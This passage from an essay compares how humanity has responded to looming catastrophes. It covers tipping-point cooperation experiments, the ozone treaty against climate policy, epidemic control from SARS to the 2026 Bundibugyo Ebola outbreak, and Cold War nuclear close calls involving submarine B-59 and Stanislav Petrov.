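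When everybody knew the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups avoided the catastrophe. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten did. The third set of groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, and in the fourth set the loss was uncertain too. None of the 20 groups in these two sets avoided the catastrophe. Sixteen made it certain, and the best of the other four still faced an 80% chance of it.

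The incentives explain the difference. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group is one chip short, a player who withholds that chip saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the player, plus the 5-cent return, so an expensive chip is worth much less to the player than its €1 price. The same chip is worth €2 to the group of ten, so everybody would gain if everybody bought the expensive chips, but each player does better by leaving it to the others.

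Uncertainty also made the promises less reliable. Players who didn't know the threshold pledged nearly 16 chips each on average, slightly more than those who knew it, but contributed about 8. Of the players who knew the threshold, 98% gave at least what they had pledged.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how much uncertainty about the threshold a group can tolerate and still cooperate. If the possible thresholds span *R* chips, contributing one more chip reduces a player's expected loss by €15/*R* and costs the player €0.95, after subtracting the player's own return. Cooperation can therefore sustain itself only if *R* is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

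| Possible thresholds | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 |

The other six groups in the 145–155 treatment had at least a 30% chance of escaping. Cooperation collapsed when the range widened from 10 to 20, as the formula predicts. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so exactly that they are probably the same games, which leaves three new treatments and 30 new groups.

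These results suggest that scientists could help a failing negotiation succeed by locating the threshold more precisely. A larger experiment is less encouraging. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell put 750 people into groups of five and gave each player 40 tokens. A group that missed the threshold lost 90% of its remaining tokens. All 25 groups given a known threshold of 100 tokens reached it, but only 64% of groups reached a known threshold of 150. The higher threshold left a player who contributed a fair share with 10 tokens, compared with 4 for someone who contributed nothing and suffered the loss, so players gained less by cooperating.

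Some groups began with an uncertain threshold of around 100 and were warned halfway through that it was actually close to 150. They immediately contributed more, but they had already contributed too little in the first five rounds. Only 36% of the groups with the most precise warning reached 150. Among groups with a vaguer warning the figure was 28%, the same as among groups that had faced an uncertain threshold of around 150 from the start.

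The success rates themselves are weak evidence of how governments would behave. The players were equals who met once, risked small sums and could not punish anyone. Countries differ greatly in size, negotiate for decades, and can offer each other money or threaten to restrict trade, as the ozone negotiators did.

### How governments protected the ozone layer

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy it. CFCs are too stable to break down near the ground, so they drift upwards until ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to another oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone, so one chlorine atom can destroy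 thousands of ozone molecules.

Although nobody had yet measured any damage to the ozone layer, the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. Other uses continued to grow. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but not to cut production.

Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They acted before scientists had proved that CFCs were causing the Antarctic hole, whereas the American committee on leaded petrol had wanted that kind of proof in 1926. As the evidence improved, the governments tightened the treaty, agreeing in 1990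 to end the use of CFCs and in 1992 to do so sooner.

Replacements for CFCs became available partly because companies expected regulation. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it revived the research and supported international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. A small number of companies made most of the world's supply, and several of them expected to sell the replacements.

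The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that this turned a problem of free-riding into one of coordination. For example, a country might gain 10 units by staying out but lose 0.2 units of trade for every member. With 20 members it would lose only 4 units, so it stays out, but with 100 it would lose 20, so it joins. Once there are more than 50 members, outsiders do better by joining, and each new member gives the rest a stronger reason to follow.

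The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 its members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer countries' added cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. China and India had held out for such help, and both joined within two years.

### The world without the treaty

*What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (Newman et al., 2009) estimated what the treaty prevented by simulating an atmosphere in which production kept growing by 3% a year. The simulated world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. Severe depletion at the poles lasted all year. By 2060, the summer radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled across the northern mid-latitudes.

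The chemistry behind this counterfactual is well established, but it is doubtful that people would have let production grow by 3% a year from 1987 to 2065, a tenfold increase. They would probably have intervened as skin cancers multiplied, so the 67% figure is a warning in Schubert's sense rather than a prediction. But the main CFCs remain in the atmosphere for roughly 50 to 100 years, so even a late response would have left lasting damage, and the case for calling this an averted catastrophe doesn't depend on the most extreme figure.

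According to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* (2025), countries have eliminated more than 99% of the controlled substances. The official 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. If the Antarctic forecast is right, the recovery will finish 92 years after the original warning. A new assessment was due in 2026.

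Individual years are a poor guide to this recovery. Deutschlandfunk's *Ozonloch über der Antarktis so klein wie selten* (2026) reports that in 2025 the hole was well below its average size for the second year in a row. A year later it was the largest in a decade, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The cause was an unusually large polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates cold air over the Antarctic. Paul Newman, who led the simulation study, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 10–20% larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000.

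Some of the replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals, called hydrofluorocarbons, do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down as well. *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius* (Braun, 2023) reports an official estimate that this phase-down will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100.

### How governments have responded to climate change

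Petteri Taalas, then head of the World Meteorological Organization, said that "ozone action sets a precedent for climate action". Governments have tried to follow that precedent, and in 1992 they signed a framework convention on climate change. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target, and the shared aim is to keep warming well below 2°C and if possible to 1.5°C.

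The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates every year how much warming to expect by 2100. These are conditional forecasts, unlike many of the predictions of climate apocalypse whose dates have passed.

| Year of UNEP's report | Under current policies | If countries fulfil their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

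Part of this movement comes from changes in the calculations. Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025) reports that new methods accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement in 2025. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports that the outlook for the pledges worsened in 2026 because the United States had left the Paris Agreement and researchers had revised past emissions upwards.

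Those who see a partial success compare these figures with UNEP's 2015 projections of 3–3.5°C. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports that UNEP credits much of the decline to the Paris Agreement. The Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025) attributes the improvement between 2024 and 2025 to the rapid spread of solar panels and electric vehicles in China and Europe. The progress also doesn't depend on any one government. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2025) explains that in 2025 UNEP expected lower emissions elsewhere to outweigh the American reversal over the next few years.

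Those who see a failure compare the response with what governments promised. In October 2026 UNEP concluded that the world could no longer avoid overshooting 1.5°C by a substantial margin. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) sets out the best path that remains. Warming would peak at 1.7–1.8°C around the middle of the century, with about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Following that path would require much larger cuts than governments have pledged:

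| Cut in emissions from the 2025 level | Needed | Pledged |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 18% | 5–8% |
| By 2035 | 45% | 11–15% |

To bring warming back down to that level, countries would also have to take some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air, or roughly eight years of current emissions. Nobody knows whether that is possible. Emissions in 2025 were an estimated 58.4 billion tonnes, too close to the previous year's total to show whether they had peaked. *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* (National Herald, 2026) quotes UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, as saying, "We procrastinated, and now we are saying this window has closed".

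The political scientist David Victor had expected this. MIRI's *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence* quotes him as saying that holding warming to 2°C would take actions "so heroic that we're not going to see them on this planet". The world has not yet passed 2°C, but current policies lead well beyond it.

The two readings are compatible because they use different comparisons. Governments have probably made the worst outcomes less likely, but they have also missed their own target. The claim of partial success is less secure because it rests on a fall in projected warming, and later governments could reverse the policies behind that fall. The United States had cut its emissions by 17% from their 2005 level when it abandoned its pledge to cut them by 61% by 2035. Cheaper technology, rather than diplomacy, may also explain some of the fall in projected warming, although German subsidies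 and Chinese industrial policy helped to make solar panels cheap.

### Why the outcomes differ

| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | A few groups of chemicals, from a small number of producers | Energy, farming and land use in every country |
| Substitutes | Practical for most uses within about ten years | Cheap for electricity and many vehicles, expensive for steel, cement and flying |
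| Benefit to a large country from acting alone | Very large, by American estimates | Disputed |
| Penalty for staying out | Trade restrictions | None in the Paris Agreement |
| Help for poorer countries | A fund to cover the added cost | Rich countries reached their promised $100 billion a year two years late |
| Result | Over 99% of controlled substances eliminated | Emissions close to their record |

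Few people dispute that the size of the task explains much of the difference. Replacing the gas in a refrigerator is easier than replacing the power station that runs it, and the CFC industry was far less important to any economy than the oil, gas and coal industries.

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein puts most weight on national self-interest. He cites American estimates from the 1980s that controlling CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of well over $1 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country acted. For the Kyoto Protocol, he cites an estimated cost to the United States of $325 billion and a benefit of $12 billion. By these figures, the United States stood to gain from acting alone on ozone, like the large actor in the volunteer's dilemma, but not on climate. The Kyoto estimate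 is old, and many economists now expect much greater damage from warming.

Barrett and Dannenberg give more weight to the treaty's design. They blame the failure of climate negotiations on uncertainty about where the dangerous threshold lies. That can't be the whole explanation, because the negotiators in Montreal didn't know of a precise threshold for ozone either. They argue that trade restrictions encouraged countries to cooperate there, as fear of a known threshold does in laboratory experiments. Sunstein's figures suggest that the United States would have acted without such restrictions, but they don't account for nearly every other country joining. The treaty may have begun from self-interest, with trade restrictions and money then bringing in the remaining countries. Trade penalties would be less useful where a single country outside the treaty can cause the catastrophe, which is one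 difficulty in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

It is also unclear how much the substitutes led to the agreement and how much they resulted from it. If governments had to wait for cheap alternatives, the ozone treaty was mostly good luck. But DuPont resumed its research when regulation became likely, which suggests that governments can help produce such alternatives. Solar power supports the same view, though it needed decades of subsidies to become cheap.

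Two cases that differ in so many ways cannot show which difference mattered most. A better test of the trade explanation began in January 2026, when the European Union's charge on the carbon in imported steel, cement and some other goods took effect. Exporters can reduce the charge if their own governments make them pay for their emissions. If many of those governments adopt carbon prices to avoid the charge, that will support Barrett and Dannenberg. If they retaliate with tariffs instead, the ozone treaty's method may work only when the restricted goods are a small part of world trade.

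## Responding faster than the harm spreads

Governments can agree on a remedy and still fail because the harm grows faster than they can respond. Epidemics are the best-documented examples. Each infected person can infect several others, so cases multiply, while a health service adds staff, beds and tests gradually.

### When isolation is enough

The *basic reproduction number*, R₀, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. An epidemic can grow only if R₀ is above one. The symbol θ stands for the share of transmission from people who have no symptoms yet or never develop them.

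Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, modelled a simple response in which health workers isolate people as soon as symptoms appear. If isolation prevents a share ε of the transmission that would have followed, each case infects an average of

R = R₀(1 − ε + εθ)

other people. Perfect isolation (ε = 1) reduces this to R₀θ, so it contains the outbreak only if R₀θ is below one. The average patient must infect fewer than one person before falling ill, because health workers can't isolate people they don't know are infected.

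The table applies the formula to two invented diseases.

| | SARS-like disease | Harder disease |
|---|---|---|
| R₀ | 3 | 2.5 |
| θ | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| R with perfect isolation | 0.30 | 1.13 |
| R with 90% effective isolation | 0.57 | 1.26 |
| R with 75% effective isolation | 0.98 | 1.47 |

The disease that is harder to control is less contagious, but even perfect isolation can't stop it. A hundred cases would still lead to about 113 in the next round of infections and about 325 in the tenth. With the same isolation, a hundred cases of the SARS-like disease would lead to 30, then 9, then about 3.

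Contact tracing can make up the difference. Health workers look for people a patient may have infected and quarantine them before they fall ill. With perfect isolation, the harder disease would die out if tracers quarantined more than 11% of newly infected people before they infected anyone. If isolation were only 75% effective, tracers would need to reach 32%.

Contact tracers often arrive too late, and they can only start from known patients. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, a systematic review, describes a British model in which R fell from 3 to below one once tracers found 71% of contacts, but the model assumed that tracers reached these contacts before they infected anybody. In another model in the review, isolation and tracing were not enough to control most plausible outbreaks within three months. Partial tracing is more useful when R₀ is barely above one. *Quantifying H5N1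 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations* simulated bird flu with an R₀ of 1.1, assuming that 40% of infections caused no symptoms. Tracing 40% of contacts, together with self-isolation, reduced the average outbreak from 41 cases to fewer than 10.

Delays in isolating patients have the same effect as a higher θ, because the patients infect people in the meantime. Starting the response late also leaves more cases to deal with. Fraser and colleagues give the approximate doubling time of an outbreak as ln(2) × T/(R₀ − 1), where T is the average time between a person's infection and the infections they cause. If T is 5 days, the harder disease doubles every 2.3 days, so a two-week delay multiplies cases by about 67. A disease with an R₀ of 1.8 and a T of 15 days, roughly like Ebola, doubles every 13 days, so the same delay only roughly doubles them.

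The model assumes that people mix evenly, but in many epidemics a few patients cause most of the infections. In *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, Thompson, Bansal and colleagues consider R₀ and θ a useful rule of thumb but describe other obstacles to control, such as symptoms that are mild or resemble those of common illnesses. They also point out that "control" can mean eliminating a disease, stopping its growth or keeping hospitals from being overwhelmed, so two governments with the same number of cases may disagree about whether they have succeeded.

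### SARS, Ebola and COVID-19

| | SARS | Ebola in West Africa | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known cases | November 2002 | December 2013 | December 2019 |
| First official reports | February 2003 | March 2014 | 31 December 2019 |
| Global alarm | 12 March 2003 | 8 August 2014 | 30 January 2020 |
| Effective action | March–April 2003 | From about September 2014 | January–March 2020 in some countries, later elsewhere |
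| Reported cases | 8,096 | Over 28,600 | Over 770 million |
| Reported deaths | 774 | Over 11,000 | Over 7 million |

The World Health Organization (WHO) took nearly four months to raise a global alarm for SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), about twice as long as for COVID-19. Chinese officials hid the extent of the SARS epidemic until April 2003. By then a doctor from southern China had infected other guests at a Hong Kong hotel, and they had carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. Hospitals nevertheless stopped the epidemic by isolating patients and tracing their contacts, and WHO declared it contained on 5 July.

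This was possible because of how the virus spread. Fraser and colleagues estimated an R₀ of 2–4 for Hong Kong and a θ below 11%, so R₀θ was at most 0.44. The amount of virus in patients' bodies peaked five to ten days after they fell ill, which gave hospitals time to isolate them. *Model Parameters and Outbreak Control for SARS* gives weaker support, because R stayed above one in a quarter of its estimates even with perfect isolation. SARS is also a weak test of the formula, because Fraser and colleagues wrote after the epidemic, partly to explain why it had ended.

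A public inquiry in Ontario, where 44 people died, blamed a neglected public health system and hospitals that waited for proof of how the virus spread before protecting their staff. Toronto relaxed its precautions in May 2003, thinking the outbreak was over, and a second wave followed.

Ebola in West Africa should have been easier to contain. Its R₀ was about 1.7–2.0, and patients hardly ever infect anyone before they have symptoms, so R₀θ was close to zero. Isolation had to prevent only 41–50% of transmission. Nigeria showed that this was possible after a traveller brought the virus to Lagos in July 2014. Health workers followed about 900 contacts and ended the outbreak after 20 cases.

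In Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone the response to Ebola came too late. Doctors took about three months to identify the virus. In June 2014 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control, but WHO did not declare an emergency until August. In 2015 an independent panel appointed by WHO called this delay unjustifiable. The panel also blamed WHO for its weak emergency capacity and governments for not building the disease surveillance they had promised after SARS.

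COVID-19 was harder to contain because people spread it before they felt ill. Early estimates put R₀ at roughly 2–3 and θ at about 40–60%, which puts R₀θ between 0.8 and 1.8. Even at the lower end, isolation that was 75% effective would have left R at 1.1. Thompson and colleagues consider transmission without symptoms a key reason why this virus still circulates and SARS does not.

WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency when it knew of fewer than 100 cases outside China. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the pandemic at the request of WHO's members, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have done so about a week earlier. The panel was more critical of what followed, calling February 2020 a lost month because most governments waited to see how the virus would spread.

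### Late action or a difficult virus?

When R₀θ is high, isolation is not enough, but governments can also close borders, test people without symptoms and limit everyone's contacts. If isolation is 75% effective, halving all contacts would reduce R for the harder disease in the first table from 1.47 to 0.73. Thompson and colleagues list Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and China among the countries that tried to eliminate COVID-19 in this way.

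Countries that faced much the same virus in 2020 had very different results.

| Country | Reported COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020 | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About 73,500 | 1,100 |
| South Korea | About 900 | 17 |
| New Zealand | 25 | 5 |
| Vietnam | 35 | 0.4 |

Some of this was luck. New Zealand is remote and found its first case only at the end of February, whereas travellers had brought the virus to Britain many times before anyone noticed it spreading. But Britain is also an island, and Vietnam has a long land border with China. Differences in how countries counted deaths can't explain a gap this large either, so much of it probably reflects what governments did and when.

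In November 2025 the United Kingdom's Covid-19 inquiry concluded that the government had done too little, too late. It cited modelling that suggested a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England during the first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. That estimate is uncertain because people had already begun to avoid each other before the lockdown. With an earlier lockdown, some people who escaped infection in the spring might also have caught the virus that winter instead.

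Postponing infections saves lives if a remedy arrives in the meantime. New Zealand kept the virus out for most of the period before its adults could be vaccinated, and then reopened. China held the virus back for almost three years, but many of its oldest citizens had not received enough vaccine doses when it abandoned its restrictions in December 2022. By then a far more contagious variant was circulating, and probably more than a million people died in the wave that followed.

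COVID-19 was so hard to contain because of the virus itself, but late action explains much of the difference in how countries fared in the first year. A government facing an outbreak that doubles every few days has to act before it knows how bad the outbreak will be. It will sometimes act on a false alarm, as the United States did over swine flu in 1976.

### Smallpox and polio

The campaign to eradicate smallpox, which people often cite as proof that humanity can defeat a disease, did not have to be quick. Smallpox had been killing people for centuries, and vaccinators who missed a village could return the next year. WHO intensified its campaign in 1967, when smallpox still infected more than ten million people a year. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

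Smallpox was highly contagious. Fraser and colleagues estimated an R₀ of 4–10 but a θ of no more than 20%, and predicted that effective isolation and tracing could control it even at the highest R₀. Its other features also helped:

- It infected only humans, so it could not return from animals.
- Nearly every infected person developed a distinctive rash, which showed vaccinators where the virus was.
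- Survivors were immune, usually for life.
- A single dose of vaccine gave lasting protection, even to many people who had been exposed a few days earlier, and the freeze-dried form survived in hot climates.

Vaccinators could therefore find each case and vaccinate everyone around it. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* notes that tracing and quarantine had worked against smallpox long before, in the Leicester method, but that they failed against foot-and-mouth disease in British livestock.

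Edward Jenner demonstrated a smallpox vaccine in 1796, 181 years before the last natural case. The disease killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century alone. Eradication was a great achievement, and it is evidence that people can finish a task given unlimited attempts, but it is not evidence that they can stop a new danger in time.

Polio also has no animal host and has had effective vaccines since the 1950s, yet it has outlasted every deadline for its eradication. In 1988 governments resolved to eradicate it by 2000. Later plans set targets of 2005, 2012 and 2018, and the programme now hopes to certify the end of wild polio in 2027.

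The main biological difference is that most polio infections cause no symptoms. Only about one in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread widely before anyone finds a case. Children need several doses of the oral vaccine, which contains a weakened live virus. Where few children have been vaccinated, this weakened virus can itself spread and regain the ability to paralyse people.

Wild polio cases have fallen by more than 99% since 1988, and the virus remains endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. But eliminating the last cases has been difficult. Dawn's *Decline in polio cases in Pakistan during 2025* (2025) reports 20 cases in Pakistan in 2022, 6 in 2023, 74 in 2024 and 30 in 2025, though the 2025 count later rose to 31. In July 2026, WHO saw a "historic opportunity" to stop transmission in Pakistan, according to Gulf News' *WHO sees ‘historic opportunity’ to end polio in Pakistan*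 (2026). Pakistan had reported three cases that year by then, and Afghanistan seven. Later that year, *To end polio, we must reach children still being missed* (Memish and Ahmed, 2026) put the totals at seven in Pakistan and 42 in Afghanistan, twice Afghanistan's total for all of 2025.

Vaccinators still miss the same children because fighting and restrictions on access keep them out of some areas, and because some parents refuse the vaccine. The global programme is also short of money. The National's *Polio funding cuts and war threaten 40-year effort to wipe out disease* (2025) reports that it expected a 30% cut in 2026 and a shortfall of $1.7 billion up to 2029. Missed deadlines have cost money and left more children paralysed, but the programme could set a new deadline each time, a second chance that governments don't get in a fast epidemic.

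### Ebola in Congo and Uganda in 2026

An Ebola outbreak in 2026 tested how much preparedness had improved since the West African epidemic. The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared the outbreak on 15 May. allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* reports that genetic analysis suggested it had begun as early as February. A series of deaths had frightened residents since 30 March, and doctors had mistaken several early infections for more common diseases such as malaria. WHO learned of an unknown, deadly illness only on 5 May.

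The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the usual Ebola virus, and the standard field test could not detect it. Local tests came back negative, and two early samples, collected on 3 and 7 May, did not reach the national laboratory in Kinshasa until 14 May, according to allAfrica's *Ebola* (2026). Jennifer Nuzzo, an epidemiologist, stresses that scientists had known about the virus for nearly two decades and had tests for it. In *Known pathogen, unprepared system* (2026), she argues that if the world struggles to deploy tests for a known virus, it will probably respond badly to a new one.

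By 30 November Congo had recorded 12,254 cases and 6,025 deaths, according to Euronews' *Ebola outbreak kills more than 6,000 in DR Congo* (2026). It was the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record. Báo Gia Lai's *Dịch Ebola tại Congo diễn biến nghiêm trọng* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that cases and deaths rose about twice as fast in the outbreak's first six months as at the same stage of the West African outbreak.

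The virus also reached Uganda, where doctors confirmed it on the day Congo declared its outbreak. Gavi's *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026) reports that the health ministry quarantined contacts at once and began admitting patients to an isolation unit within six hours. Uganda had 20 confirmed cases and two deaths, and announced on 28 July that it had stopped local transmission.

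At least 15 of Uganda's 20 cases had come from Congo, so the disease had many chances to cause a large epidemic in Uganda. *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures* (2026) simulated a disease with a reproduction number of 2. One infected arrival started an outbreak in about 33% of simulations, and six did so in about 90%. If each arrival has the same independent chance, 15 would start an outbreak more than 99% of the time. This suggests that fast isolation was more important than luck in Uganda, although the model doesn't describe that outbreak.

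The comparison is somewhat unfair to Congo. Uganda knew from its first confirmed case which virus it was facing, whereas Congo's outbreak had probably been growing for about three months. Congo also had to respond in a war zone. Xinhua's *WHO warns Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains concerning* (2026) reports that WHO had verified 81 attacks on health care by 12 November. One attack that month disrupted the monitoring of more than 1,000 contacts and left three confirmed patients unaccounted for.

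By then the response was large. According to a joint statement by aid agencies, published by allAfrica as *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), laboratories able to test for the virus had increased from two to more than two dozen, and treatment centres had nearly 2,000 beds. Several early centres of the outbreak were under control. But 400–500 new cases were still appearing each week, and many patients never reached those beds. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that 452 of the 720 most recent deaths (63%) occurred outside treatment centres. WHO's regional director, Mohamed Janabi, had said in August, "We are chasing the virus, the virus is ahead of us", according to The Standard's *Ebola may have been spreading in DRC weeks before it was detected* (2026).

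### The Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 led governments to negotiate new rules for the next pandemic. In May 2025 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, after a committee vote of 124 to none with 11 abstentions. It commits countries to improve prevention and surveillance and to share medical supplies more fairly, but it doesn't allow WHO to order lockdowns or vaccination. It will take effect only after 60 countries ratify it. The United States, which left WHO in January 2026, is not taking part.

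Countries cannot yet sign the agreement because they have not finished an annex on the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system. Under this system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and would receive a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. The agreement sets a target for participating manufacturers to make 20% of their pandemic products available to WHO, at least half of that for free.

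Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* explains the main dispute. Richer countries want researchers and companies to use pathogens' genetic sequences anonymously. Poorer countries fear that nobody could then trace which company had used their data, so they would hand it over without any guarantee of receiving the vaccines. Supporters of open access reply that registration and contracts could slow research when speed matters most. Both sides have a reasonable point, but without a compromise, a country may delay sharing samples that everyone else needs.

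Negotiators were meant to finish the annex by May 2026, but Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reports that they asked for up to another year. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that in September they were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. In November, with the Ebola outbreak still growing, governments again promised to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

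Even a completed agreement would leave a gap between detecting a new pathogen and having a vaccine. The first widely tested COVID-19 vaccine received authorisation 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and an international effort called the 100 Days Mission aims to reduce this to 100. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases and doubles every week would reach about two million cases in 100 days. Until a vaccine was available, health workers would have to slow the outbreak with isolation, tracing and limits on contact, and they could start only once somebody had noticed it.

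## Nuclear close calls and what survival shows

During the Cold War, a missile launched from the United States could reach the Soviet Union in about half an hour. Anyone trying to prevent an accidental nuclear war therefore had only minutes, compared with the days or weeks that health workers have to respond to an outbreak.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. According to *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), many people at the time feared that the world would soon succumb to nuclear war unless governments banned the weapons or put them under international control.

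People may have reliably prevented nuclear war, the danger may always have been low, or the world may have been lucky. Only the first explanation would be a reason to rely on later actors. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, describes the argument that the danger was low because leaders know how terrible nuclear war would be and have come to regard using the weapons as taboo. Russia Matters quotes General George Butler, who took over the US Strategic Air Command in 1991, as saying that the world escaped by "some combination of skill, luck and divine intervention", and mostly by divine intervention.

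### The submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet submarines left for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) reports that all four had authority to fire without an order from Moscow. On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American warships surrounded one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives meant to signal it to surface. The crew had been out of contact for two days, the heat was extreme and the batteries were running out. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun.

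The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board. He recalled that Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo while the submarine was still underwater, and that Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, persuaded him to surface instead. According to National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man*, three senior officers had to consent, and only Arkhipov refused.

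According to later testimony, the most dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced. The National Security Archive (2022), an American research institute, published a translation of Arkhipov's only known public account, a talk he gave in 1997. He described aircraft passing 20–30 metres overhead, blinding searchlights and gunfire close to the submarine. He said the captain might have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and once they were under water nobody would have asked whether the plane had been firing at them or around them. Arkhipov left out his own role and avoided discussing the nuclear torpedo.

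Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, was more direct in a 2012 interview. He said Savitsky called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but could not get down the narrow stairway because a signals officer and his equipment were blocking it. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down.

These accounts agree that Savitsky wanted the torpedo ready, but they differ on how far the preparations went. Ketov said the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Peace News, which summarises the historian Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, gives a version based partly on that officer's memories. In that version, Savitsky reached the control room and the crew had to close the torpedo tube doors afterwards. Apart from Arkhipov, none of these witnesses saw the exchange on the tower.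 Arkhipov had reasons to play it down, since he thought the journalist who revealed the story wanted to discredit the Soviet military. The commanders' draft report from December 1962 doesn't mention the incident.

It is also uncertain what would have followed a launch. The Americans did not know that the submarine had a nuclear weapon. President Kennedy might have limited his response to the nuclear destruction of American ships to the sea, or he might have ordered a much larger attack.

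Arkhipov's intervention probably reduced the danger, but it depended on chance. He could travel on only one of the four submarines, and in the later accounts he had time to act because someone got stuck on the stairs.

### The alarm at Serpukhov-15

In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a Soviet command centre near Moscow that used satellites to watch for American missile launches. Shortly after midnight, the computer reported a launch with "high reliability", and then several more. Relations with the United States were very tense because Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board.

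*The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) explains that Petrov's training had led him to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack. RFE/RL reports that his screen showed five and that he distrusted the newly installed system. Ground radar did not confirm the launches. Petrov correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. A satellite had registered reflected sunlight as missiles.

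Nobody seriously disputes these events, but Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, rejects the conclusion that Petrov prevented a war. On his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), he argues that the story wrongly assumes the Soviet Union would launch its missiles on a warning alone. Soviet forces planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. In the 1980s they were also preparing to launch while an attack was under way, but only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

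Petrov was also far from the decision to launch, which only the top leadership could make. The computer automatically sent its alarm to at least three higher levels of command. If all of them had believed it, Podvig says, they would at most have issued a preliminary command that made retaliation possible. He still thinks Petrov acted bravely and correctly.

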